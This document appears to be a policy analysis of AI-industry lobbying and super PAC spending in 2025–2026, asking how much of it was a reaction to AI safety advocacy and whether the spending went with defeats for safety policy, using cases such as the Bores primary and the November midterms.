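Some companies favour more oversight, as POGO notes, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, overstated the case when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". Anthropic, one of the three companies whose spending POGO added up, is the clearest case. It endorsed SB 53 and has given $40 million to Public First Action. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reports that the company called for "flexible regulation" when it announced the first $20 million, though that phrase could cover many kinds of rules.

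Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, points out that Anthropic publicly opposed SB 1047, the stricter California bill of 2024, before it endorsed what she calls the far weaker SB 53. But Anthropic had asked for changes to SB 1047 in July 2024, and after the legislature made many of them, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A company's position on a single bill can therefore change within a few weeks, and a quarterly report would list all of its lobbying under the same bill number.

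Critics, including some members of Congress, suspect that Anthropic supports regulation for commercial advantage. Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, quotes James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, who says a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". That motive would explain support for a federal licence required of every developer better than it explains support for SB 53, which reserves its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and so spares the small rivals that Anthropic would supposedly want to burden.

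For the funder, a company's motive matters less than the text of the rule it supports. If Anthropic lobbies for an incident-reporting rule that she also wants, the money helps her side even if the company hopes to gain from it. The motive matters more when the company can use its support to shape the details, because the rule that passes may then be weaker or narrower than one she would count as a success.

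It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's lobbying helped or hurt AI safety. The company worked with the White House on an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project. The order lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to test a model for cybersecurity risks before release. If the alternative was no testing at all, OpenAI's lobbying for the order probably improved safety. If Congress would otherwise have passed a binding requirement, the lobbying may have helped prevent one. Exame notes that in March 2025 OpenAI proposed regulatory relief in return for cooperation with the government, which makes the second possibility more plausible but doesn't prove it.

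Nvidia's clearest stated position is on chip exports. In January 2025 it publicly attacked the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited sales of advanced chips to much of the world. Anthropic supported the rule but wanted some changes, and its 2026 report lists the rule by docket number. Adding up both companies' lobbying on export controls would therefore combine spending for strict controls with spending against them.

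Meta and Google have mostly opposed safety advocates. Google opposed SB 1047, and Meta created a California committee to back candidates who favour fewer AI rules. Both nonetheless signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026 with OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and xAI. The signatories promised internal controls, board oversight and outside audits, Infobae reported, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Safety advocates also want outside audits, but a company can accept audits it arranges itself and still fight a law requiring them. Signing the accord is therefore weak evidence of how a company will lobby on the next bill.

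A funder can classify some of this lobbying as support or opposition, because public letters, endorsements and committee analyses show companies' positions on particular bills. For the many entries that list only "artificial intelligence", she would be guessing.

### Lobbying and company size

Anthropic's quarterly lobbying spending doubled in a year, from $1.01 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to Legilist, to $2.11 million in the third quarter of 2026. Its quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold over the same period, from $1.4 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026), to $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express. Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) gives the later figure as $17 billion. All three accounts draw on the results in the company's amended prospectus.

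| Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Lobbying ($ million) | Lobbying as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 1.4 | 1.01 | 0.072% |
| January–March 2026 | 4.72 | 1.56 | 0.033% |
| April–June 2026 | 11.56 | 1.97 | 0.017% |
| July–September 2026 | 16.96 | 2.11 | 0.012% |

(The first-quarter revenue is the nine-month total of $33.24 billion less the two later quarters.)

Anthropic's lobbying spending has grown more slowly than both its revenue and its headcount. Revenue grew so fast that almost anything would have shrunk relative to it, so headcount, which grew more slowly, is a useful second comparison. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, roughly 170 percent more than a year earlier, while its lobbying spending grew by 109 percent. Lobbying spending per employee therefore fell from about $515 in the third quarter of 2025 to about $400 in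 the third quarter of 2026.

At Nvidia, by contrast, lobbying has grown faster than revenue. The company reported $640,000 of lobbying in 2024 and revenue of $130.5 billion for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, so lobbying took about 0.0005 percent of revenue. It reported $1.25 million of lobbying for April through June 2026, or 0.0013 percent of the $96.2 billion in revenue that Fortune reported for the quarter to late July. The periods don't match exactly, but a few weeks' difference can't explain a share more than twice as large. Nvidia then raised its lobbying by 72 percent in the third quarter, when it would have needed about $165 billion in quarterly revenue to keep the ratio level.

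Anthropic spends roughly ten times as much on lobbying per dollar of revenue as Nvidia does, although the two companies use different accounting methods. A funder who used this ratio to measure hostility to regulation would rank Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, as more hostile than Nvidia.

The ratio is more useful for checking a claim about growth. When a company doubles its lobbying but has itself grown much faster, ordinary expansion could explain the increase as well as mobilisation against a threat could. A larger company has more customers, contracts and buildings, and more laws that apply to it, and it hires people to deal with them. Anthropic's figures fit that explanation, though they can't show it is right. Nvidia's fit it less well, most likely because of the dispute over chip exports.

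The ratio also shows that money barely constrains these companies' lobbying. Anthropic could have afforded to keep lobbying at its 2025 share of revenue, which would have meant spending about $12 million in the third quarter of 2026 instead of $2.11 million. Something other than cost holds the figure down, perhaps a shortage of good lobbyists or the limited number of officials worth meeting.

The ratio can't measure political pressure. A meeting with a senator's staff costs about the same for a company with $1 billion in revenue as for one with $100 billion, and it may go better for the larger company, which employs more people in the senator's state. A company's influence can grow while the share of revenue it spends falls, so a funder would be wrong to take comfort from a falling share.

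The decline in the table also depends on counting only lobbying. Anthropic announced its second $20 million gift to Public First Action in July 2026, about nine and a half times what it spent on federal lobbying that quarter. Including the gift, its political spending comes to roughly 0.13 percent of revenue for the quarter, nearly double lobbying's share a year earlier.

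## Did safety advocacy cause the spending to rise?

To estimate what share of the spending safety advocacy caused, the funder has to imagine the same years without the campaign for safety rules. OpenAI still releases ChatGPT, companies still build data centres and sell chips, and state legislators still write bills on deepfakes and hiring software, but nobody organises for safety plans, incident reports or audits. If the industry actually spent S and would have spent S₀ in that world, the share is (S − S₀) / S. The order of events, the donors' explanations, another industry's record and older research on lobbying help narrow down S₀, but none gives a number.

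### The order of events

AI lobbying grew fastest in percentage terms before there was a frontier-safety bill. By Public Citizen's count, the number of federal lobbyists who mentioned AI rose by 878 in 2023, or 66 percent. Scott Wiener did not introduce SB 1047 until February 2024. The number rose by another 891 that year and by 469 in 2025, when the legislatures of California and New York both passed frontier laws. If companies had been reacting mainly to such bills, lobbying would probably have grown slowly at first and faster later.

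Safety advocates were already prominent in 2023. In March an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May many leading researchers and company heads signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The same month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models. If these warnings helped persuade Congress to hold hearings, and the hearings drew in lobbyists, then safety advocacy caused some of the 2023 increase even without a bill. But ChatGPT would have brought AI before Congress anyway, and much of the increase came from companies, such as defence contractors, that rules for frontier models would not affect.

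The companies' own lobbying spending rose at different times. OpenAI's federal lobbying grew almost sevenfold in 2024, the year it opposed SB 1047, and by 70 percent in 2025. Anthropic's more than quadrupled in 2025, when it supported SB 53. Nvidia's rose more than sevenfold that year, during its fight over chip exports. Only the timing of OpenAI's increase fits a reaction against a safety bill, and a start-up with a hit product would have hired lobbyists in 2024 anyway.

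Positions on bills are clearer evidence than spending. More than 150 organisations and individuals opposed SB 1047, outnumbering supporters by more than three to one, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. The bill also led venture capital firms to campaign in Sacramento. Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, argued in a June 2024 podcast interview that its passage would set a precedent for other states. Without the bill, the firm would have had no such reason to campaign there that summer. But it had already registered to lobby in Washington in 2023, so SB 1047 didn't bring it into politics.

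The evidence from New York is more mixed. The American Innovators Network, the Andreessen Horowitz-backed coalition that fought the RAISE Act, was campaigning by June 2025, two months before Leading the Future existed. Route Fifty's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* reports that the coalition planned to spend more than $100,000 on advertising, lobbying and fieldwork. Of the three bills its memo opposed, only the RAISE Act concerned severe harm from frontier models. The others covered ethical and transparent AI more generally and the disclosure of training data. The coalition's members would have had a reason to campaign in Albany even without the RAISE Act, though probably a smaller one.

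Leading the Future launched on 25 August 2025, eight weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws. New York's RAISE Act had passed in June and was waiting for Governor Hochul's decision, and California's SB 53 was nearing its final votes. The group chose New York, California, Illinois and Ohio as its first states, according to *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). It therefore began in both of the states where a frontier bill was furthest along, but a national technology campaign would very likely have included those two anyway. Late summer is also a natural time to set up a committee for the following year's midterms.

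San Francisco Public Press describes a simpler sequence, in which people lobbied to weaken California's law, then turned to New York and set up the super PAC. But the super PAC was already running when California's legislature passed SB 53 in September, so its donors weren't reacting to the bill's passage, though they may well have had the bill in mind.

The dates rule out safety bills as the start of the growth in AI lobbying. They can't show which of these events prompted the super PAC, because all of them happened within about three months.

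### The fight over preemption

The answer depends largely on why the industry wanted the moratorium. It would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, and both Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI supported it, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The House passed it as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). AI safety groups are unlikely to have produced that margin alone.

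Most of the state laws were not about frontier safety either. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. At most two of the 131 were frontier-safety laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and the count probably leaves out the RAISE Act because it dates from November. The CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, though this depends on the CCIA's own assumptions. Companies that expect over a hundred new state laws a year have a reason to seek a single federal rule, whether or not any of those laws concern catastrophic risk.

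Counting laws gives each one equal weight, but some matter much more to the industry than others. A frontier law can affect how the largest companies train and release their main product, while many of the other laws may apply only to a school district or a state agency. Safety laws therefore surely account for more of the industry's motive than their share of the count, two in 131, but nobody has a good way to estimate how much more.

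The industry's allies tried again after the moratorium failed. In November 2025, Republican lawmakers circulated new language to block enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). That attempt failed too. President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. It told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous".

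In 2026 the administration also opposed individual state bills. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, proposed a bill on public safety plans, incident reports and whistleblowers, and a House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable, and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). An indicator based on industry spending would miss this opposition because a White House letter costs companies nothing.

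Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's law on automated decisions, and the state replaced it with a weaker one in May before any judge had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comment on a statement that federal rules can override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. This campaign targeted a discrimination law, so it is weak evidence about safety advocacy.

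The bills in Congress dealt more directly with AI safety. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Later that month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze. In July the pair introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under one clause, states could no longer pass new requirements for AI developers on incident reports, outside audits or the disclosure of risks, which are the rules that safety advocates had been winning in the states.

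A funder could read the FRONTIER Act's clause overriding state laws as backlash, since without state safety laws there would have been little to override. She could also read it as a concession made to get a federal bill that the advocates had helped to bring about, because the Act would itself put duties on developers. The terms moved in the advocates' favour on 19 November, after Democrats had won both chambers, when Trahan outlined a version in which stronger state laws would survive. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte. The published accounts give no figures for company spending on either version.

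*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, the CCIA's president, defended a single national standard at a panel in Washington on 1 December. As an example of conflicting state laws, he cited online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do so. That example has nothing to do with frontier safety. If the industry objects mostly to laws of that kind, most of its spending on preemption belongs in the commercial baseline.

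### What the donors have said

When Leading the Future launched, its two leaders, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, told the Wall Street Journal that there was a "vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment" and to create a "patchwork of regulation", and called their own side "the counterforce going into next year". Taken at face value, this is close to an admission that the group was part of a backlash. In its press release, the group also said it would oppose policies that help China gain the lead in AI.

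The wording doesn't show how much of this force consists of safety advocates. Vlasto and Moffatt also accused it of keeping American workers from benefiting from the country's lead, which could describe unions or consumer groups as easily as people worried about catastrophe. The reporter Quiroz-Gutierrez linked the group to the safety debate more directly. He expected it to counter Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two prominent researchers who have warned about powerful AI, and to side mostly with David Sacks, the White House adviser who has criticised "AI doomers". That is his prediction, not something the group's donors said.

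Later statements put less weight on organised opposition. In January 2026 Vlasto and Moffatt said that lawmakers "can't afford to be distracted by demagoguery", according to NOTUS. During the spring primaries Moffatt told Fox News that the group was supporting candidates who understood the need for a national framework. At the launch, Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, had stressed economic strength and national security. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) links the founders' second round of donations to the industry's effort to fend off state rules.

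Greg Brockman, one of the four large donors, described broader motives in an interview with Wired, which Gizmodo's *OpenAI President Defends Trump Donations, Refuses to Comment on ICE* summarises. He presented himself as an apolitical founder who wants to make sure that AI benefits everyone and that a technology with a bad press gets government support. He and his wife gave as much to MAGA Inc., the pro-Trump super PAC, as to Leading the Future. Safety advocates can't plausibly have provoked the MAGA Inc. gift, which looks like an attempt to win favour with the administration. If one motive explains both gifts, then safety advocacy explains less of the gift to Leading the Future than the launch statements suggest.

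OpenAI, where Brockman is president, disowns Leading the Future. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published in the month of the Manhattan primary, the company wrote that it had never given to a super PAC, had no say in Leading the Future's activities and was not represented by any outside political group. It had commercial reasons to publish this, since its own employees were objecting to Brockman's donations. Still, a funder trying to predict OpenAI's response to the next safety bill would do better to start with the company's letters and testimony than with Brockman's donations.

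The stated reasons for this spending may not be reliable. People raising money have an incentive to exaggerate the strength of the other side, and a donor who wants to avoid regulation sounds better talking about China and jobs than about returns on his investments. The fundraising motive would make safety advocates look like a bigger cause than they were, while the wish to look constructive would lead the group to talk about a national framework and leave the advocates out.

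The donors' actions and spending are better evidence of their motives than their statements. They had already supported the moratorium, which covered every kind of state AI law, so their opposition to state regulation was never limited to safety. The network's spending to defeat Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, fits the talk of a counterforce. Its support for candidates in safe seats with little record on AI looks more like an attempt to buy goodwill in Congress than a fight against a movement. Together, the statements and actions suggest only that safety advocates were one of the donors' concerns and influenced the choice of at least one expensive target.

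### Safety money as a reply to industry money

Industry spending also prompted safety spending. Public First began as a response to Leading the Future, and Guardrails Alliance was set up partly to oppose the network that Brockman funds. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven current OpenAI employees had given Guardrails Alliance more than $215,000 by July 2026. The defeat of Bores then mobilised more safety advocates, according to NDTV Profit.

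In the super PACs, at least, industry money came before safety money, although a monthly plot would show the two rising together and might suggest that safety money provoked industry money. The early filings also lack the jump in industry money that a cycle of escalation should produce. Leading the Future's main committee took in almost nothing between the end of March and mid-October 2026, even though Public First Action said it had raised $80 million by the end of June.

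This is decent evidence against a simple arms race, though it has gaps. The industry network's nonprofit doesn't disclose its donors, so a response to Public First could have gone there. Brockman also had a separate reason to hold back his second $25 million, because his own staff objected. Without their objections, the main committee's total would have jumped, and an analyst might have mistaken a gift he had already planned for a response to Public First.

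Some of the pro-regulation network's money is a consequence of industry spending, which matters for cost-effectiveness estimates. If a funder moves a grant from research to a super PAC because Leading the Future exists, the research loses that money, and no tally of opposition spending includes the loss.

### Fairshake

The cryptocurrency industry built a nearly identical political operation without any AI safety movement to provoke it. Its super PAC, Fairshake, spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. Sledge describes a model in which an industry raises a very large fund, punishes candidates who want rules it dislikes and supports friendly candidates in both parties. Fairshake helped unseat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator sceptical of cryptocurrency, and spent $10 million against Katie Porter in a California Senate primary.

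Leading the Future copied Fairshake's idea and also drew on its donors and staff. Andreessen Horowitz was one of Fairshake's largest donors, and Vlasto is Fairshake's spokesman and media strategist. Moffatt had also held a senior role there, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC*.

Fairshake is a useful comparison because it and Leading the Future share a major investor, Andreessen Horowitz, along with some staff and the same campaign finance rules. Both also serve young industries that expect regulation to decide how much money they make, but crypto doesn't face safety advocates as AI does. Since Andreessen Horowitz funded this kind of committee in an industry without them, it might well have funded one for AI anyway. Fairshake also far outspent Leading the Future in 2026, so the AI network isn't unusually large for an industry super PAC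 of this type.

Fairshake did have opponents, though. Crypto companies had spent years in dispute with financial regulators and with legislators who wanted tighter rules, including Brown. So the comparison shows that an industry will build a super PAC when it feels threatened by regulation, wherever the threat comes from. It doesn't show whether AI investors would have felt threatened enough to do the same in August 2025 if the only bills had been about hiring software and chatbots. They probably would have, given the number of such bills.

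A second problem is that Leading the Future isn't independent of Fairshake. Fairshake's success made the next committee easier to start and more attractive to fund, because its backers already knew the consultants and had seen the method work. Some of the money that went into AI politics in 2025 may therefore be a delayed result of the crypto fight rather than a response to AI safety advocacy or the AI industry's own troubles.

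Including more industries would strengthen the comparison. Public Citizen's analysis of what it calls "corporate supremacist" super PACs covers sports betting as well as crypto and AI. A researcher could take a dozen young industries facing new rules and see how many formed super PACs and how large those were relative to industry revenue. If AI's super PACs were ordinary for an industry of its size, that would suggest AI companies would have spent about as much without safety advocacy.

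Fairshake is the best reason to think that Leading the Future would have raised most of its money even without safety advocacy. It is much weaker evidence about where the money went. Without the RAISE Act, the network would have had no obvious reason to spend millions against a state assemblyman in Manhattan.

### What earlier research says about why firms lobby

Political scientists have long noticed that government activity produces lobbyists. In *Drawing Lobbyists to Washington*, Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues (2005) tested this idea with more than 45,000 federal lobbying reports from 1996 to 2000. They sorted the reports into the 74 subject areas on the disclosure form and matched 56 of those areas, which covered about 85 percent of all lobbying, to records of congressional hearings. For each area, they counted the hearings in the same six months as the lobbying reports and calculated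 the average number over the previous ten years. They also included federal spending and the number of active businesses in each area, since these could also affect the amount of lobbying.

They found that government attention explained the amount of lobbying more consistently than either spending or the number of firms. In their account, this attention mobilises a programme's opponents as readily as its supporters. The later *Congressional and Presidential Effects on the Demand for Lobbying* (Baumgartner, Larsen-Price and colleagues, 2009) also found that hearings matter more than spending and that much lobbying responds to regulation.

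This research can support either side of the argument about AI. If congressional attention draws lobbyists, advocates who persuade a committee to hold a hearing on catastrophic risk will bring in opponents, and that part of the increase is backlash. But hearings about copyright, jobs or China would have drawn lobbyists in the same way. Leech and colleagues measured how much attention Congress paid to a subject and didn't try to trace who had won that attention. Applying their method to AI would require sorting the hearings by subject, judging which ones safety advocates had caused, and defining AI as a subject area, since the disclosure form has no code for it.

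Backlash has an older and larger precedent in the 1970s, when businesses greatly expanded their political operations. *Business of America Is Lobbying* (2012) describes that expansion as an understandable response to new regulation and social pressure. But it treats the growth of business lobbying in general as a puzzle with no obvious explanation, which is a reason not to assume that every increase was provoked.

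Once firms start lobbying, they seldom stop. *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying* (Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra, 2013) followed 3,260 publicly traded US companies from 1998 to 2006. Only 10 percent lobbied at all in those years, but a company that lobbied in one year had a 92 percent chance of lobbying in the next. In a typical year, 96 percent of the spending came from companies that had also lobbied the year before. The paper's explanation is that starting is expensive, because a company has to find lobbyists, teach them its business and get to know officials, and that companies get better at lobbying with practice.

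If 100 companies had begun lobbying on AI in 2023 because of that spring's warnings, and nothing afterwards gave them a reason to continue, about 78 would still be lobbying in 2026 at a continuation rate of 92 percent a year. An analyst who looked only at the 2026 totals might blame this large opposition on the latest safety bill. Spending in a given year therefore mostly reflects companies' earlier decisions. The real rate for AI companies could be different, since the study covers public companies and the two leading AI developers were private start-ups when they began to lobby.

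Kerr and colleagues also studied what happened in 2004, when the annual limit on H-1B visas, which let US employers hire skilled foreign workers, fell sharply because an earlier law expired. The share of companies in their sample that lobbied on immigration rose from 6 to 12 percent within a year, according to their summary for VoxEU. Almost all of the increase came from companies that already lobbied on other subjects. Companies that hadn't lobbied before didn't start, even if they depended heavily on the visas.

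A real reaction can barely show up in total spending. A company with a Washington office can move its lobbyists from tax to visas without spending more, so the number of immigration lobbyists jumps while total spending stays flat. Changes in what companies lobby about are therefore a better signal of backlash than dollar totals, and for Google or Meta they may be the only visible one. For companies without an office, starting to lobby is more informative. OpenAI first lobbied in California in 2024, the year of SB 1047, and Anthropic first registered in New York a month after the RAISE Act passed.

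A company that starts lobbying may support the bill, as Anthropic did in California, so its position also needs checking. A new mention of AI by a company that already lobbies is weak evidence by itself. The most useful signal would be a new mention of a specific safety bill, by number, from a company whose public position on that bill is known.

### A study that could estimate the share

The visa study worked because an earlier law had set the date when the limit would fall, so companies' lobbying didn't determine the timing. A similar study of AI safety would compare states and companies that faced a frontier-safety bill with those that didn't, before and after the bill appeared. The researcher would collect data on each company's lobbying by state and quarter, and separate companies the bill would bind, such as those with more than $500 million in revenue that train frontier models, from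 those it wouldn't.

Some invented figures show how the calculation would go, in thousands of dollars of lobbying per quarter.

| | Before the bill | After the bill | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered company, state with the bill | 100 | 180 | 80 |
| Covered company, other states | 100 | 130 | 30 |
| Other company, state with the bill | 100 | 120 | 20 |
| Other company, other states | 100 | 110 | 10 |

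Covered companies raised their spending by 50 more in the state with the bill than elsewhere (80 minus 30). Companies the bill did not cover raised theirs by 10 more there (20 minus 10), perhaps because the legislature was also considering other technology bills. Subtracting the second difference from the first leaves 40. The bill would therefore account for 40 of the 180 that a covered company spent after it appeared, or 22 percent.

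Real data would give a much less reliable answer. Only California and New York have passed frontier laws, and contested bills in other states, such as Utah and Illinois, bring the number of cases to a handful. Only 11 quarters separate the introduction of SB 1047 from the autumn of 2026. A table of eight companies in 50 states over those quarters would have 4,400 rows, but the rows for any one bill are correlated, so the study would have only about as many independent observations as bills.

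With so few observations, one unusual quarter can decide the result. Google's record quarter in California would look like a huge response to SB 1047, although most of the money went to the fight over journalism bills. Comparing Google's spending in California with its spending in other states wouldn't remove the error, because the journalism bills were in California too. Comparing Google with companies that SB 1047 didn't cover wouldn't help much either, since few of them had as much to lose from having to pay newspapers.

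California's bills also affect the comparison states. Midha opposed SB 1047 partly because other states might copy it, and New York later copied much of SB 53. If a company responds to a California bill by also hiring lobbyists in Albany and Springfield, the calculation subtracts that extra spending as part of the baseline, and the estimate comes out too low. Lobbying for federal preemption also makes the estimate too low, because that response to state bills takes place in Washington. Super PAC money can be included in the table only by guesswork, because a few donors gave most of it to a national committee.

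Legislators also don't introduce bills at random, but where they think the bills can pass. Companies often hear about a bill months before it is introduced, so a before-and-after comparison may count part of their reaction as spending from before the bill. States also report lobbying differently. New York's filings, which cover two months each, would suit the study, but Texas reports pay in ranges that would hardly be usable.

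Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah's next session, and New York's legislature already has a stricter successor to the RAISE Act before it. A researcher could choose the companies, comparison states and outcome measures now, before the debates begin, and then record which companies register to lobby or name the bills for the first time. Evidence from two more states would still leave a wide margin of error, but choosing the measures in advance would make it harder to pick the quarter that suited an argument.

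## Does heavier spending go with defeats for AI safety policy?

Even if the funder knew the attributable share exactly, she could not tell how much harm the money did without knowing whether heavier opposition spending goes with worse results for safety policy. The 2026 elections were the first good chance to check, and they don't show a clear link. Leading the Future spent most heavily against Alex Bores, who lost, but the winner had co-sponsored the same safety law. Its largest general-election effort failed. Most of its other candidates won, though most of them would probably have won anyway.

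### New York's 12th district

The 12th district in Manhattan is safely Democratic, so the primary on 23 June 2026 effectively chose its next member of Congress. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman with a graduate degree in computer science, was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act. His platform went well beyond that law, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. He wanted independent safety tests for frontier models and contingency plans that might include a kill switch. In April he added direct payments to the public, funded by taxes on AI use and on equity in the leading developers.

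Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025. Its first advertisement against Bores came out in December, days before Governor Hochul signed the act, and attacked what it called a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules, according to WYSU. The network then attacked Bores over Palantir, the controversial data company where he used to work. By January, Think Big, the network's Democratic arm, had reported spending $326,000 on a television and digital advertisement on that subject, according to City & State (2026). Bores sent a cease-and-desist letter alleging false statements, but the group continued its attacks. It also criticised him for taking donations from Palantir employees, although a company belonging to one of Palantir's co-founders had given the network $250,000. An analyst who sorted the advertisements by subject would class much of this campaign as unrelated to AI, even though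 AI regulation was almost certainly the reason for it.

Groups that favour stricter rules responded with more than twice as much money. A spokesperson for Jobs and Democracy PAC, Public First's Democratic arm, said that Bores's opponents wanted to end his political career in retaliation for the RAISE Act, according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*. The table gives each committee's spending in millions of dollars, with early June figures from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*.

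| Committee | Position on Bores | Early June | Around the primary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big (Leading the Future) | Against | 4.17 | 8.1 |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC (Public First) | For | 3.01 | 13.2 |
| You Can Push Back | For | 1.90 | 3.3 |
| Dream NYC | For | 0.58 | 2.5 |
| Total | | about 9.7 | about 27.1 |

The cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen funded You Can Push Back. AI workers and people with links to the AI safety and effective altruism movements funded Dream NYC. Effective altruists try to find the most effective ways to do good.

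Published totals for the race differ because they cover different rows of this table. Sledge's $21.3 million covers only the two big networks, and the $27 million in most press accounts adds the two smaller committees. Bloomberg's later figure of $15 million for Public First, published in NDTV Profit, brings the total to about $29 million.

Employees of AI companies also gave Bores more than $450,000 directly. By early June, that included $186,000 from Anthropic staff and $57,500 from OpenAI staff. OpenAI's president was helping to fund the campaign against Bores.

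Bores was the underdog from the start. Jerry Nadler, the outgoing congressman, and Hochul both endorsed Micah Lasher, who was Nadler's protégé and had been Hochul's policy director. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, put at least $10 million behind Lasher, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores. Lasher won with about 39 percent of the vote to Bores's 34 or 35. Jack Schlossberg, President Kennedy's grandson, came third with almost 11 percent, according to Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”*.

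It's hard to see the effect of the $8 million in the odds on Kalshi, a prediction market. Bores had a 10 percent chance of winning when Leading the Future entered the race and a 31 percent chance on the day before the vote. Over the same period, Lasher's chance rose from 61 to 68 percent, while the other candidates' combined chance fell from 29 percent to 1. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, argued in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that the backlash against the attacks had lifted Bores from single digits in the polls to within a few thousand votes of a seat. That's plausible, since the attacks brought him national coverage, much of it favourable. But voters might have learned about him anyway, and the money on his side may have helped too.

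The late spending doesn't seem to have moved many votes. An independent poll in April showed Bores trailing by nine points. Polls in May showed a gap of four points or less, and some had him ahead. After early June, his supporters spent about another $13.5 million and his opponents about another $4 million, and he lost by four or five points.

The result was a smaller loss for safety policy than the headlines suggested. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a national moratorium on data centre construction. In his victory speech he told the two AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them. Safety advocates probably didn't lose a vote in Congress, but they did lose a legislator who had steered a frontier-AI law to passage and would have made the subject a large part of his work there.

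After Bores lost, Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's leaders, put out a general statement of the group's priorities rather than celebrating. The victory then appears to have cost the network more than the campaign did. Brockman and his wife had promised $50 million in total and given half of it (Yildirim 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). OpenAI employees objected, according to internal Slack messages (Lovely 2026, *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*). Brockman then told staff that he had no plans to give the second $25 million, using the words "so much of a distraction" (Stan 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). That sum is about three times what the network had spent against Bores. A funder tracking only the network's receipts would have seen opposition to AI safety policy fade after the network's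 best-known success.

### Who won in November

Forty-one of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won (85 percent), with two races still uncalled when Bloomberg counted them, compared with 10 of the 17 backed by Public First (59 percent). *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) nevertheless concluded that the pro-AI super PACs struggled to turn their spending into victories. The two findings are compatible because, according to WIRED's reporting as summarised in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, Leading the Future put most of its money behind candidates who were expected to win and lost most of the competitive races it entered.

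The biggest of those losses was the Senate race in South Carolina, where committees linked to the network spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham. President Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024. Stan reports that her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost with 46.5 percent of the vote. The defeat may have had little to do with AI money, because Democrats also won nearly every statewide race in Texas that night, according to Miller and colleagues.

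In Montana's first district, the side favoring AI safety policy spent more and won. American Mission spent $590,428 to support the Republican Aaron Flint, and Guardrails Alliance, which wants stricter AI rules, spent more than $1 million against him. Flint lost, although Fox News had described the seat as reliably Republican when Leading the Future backed him in the primary.

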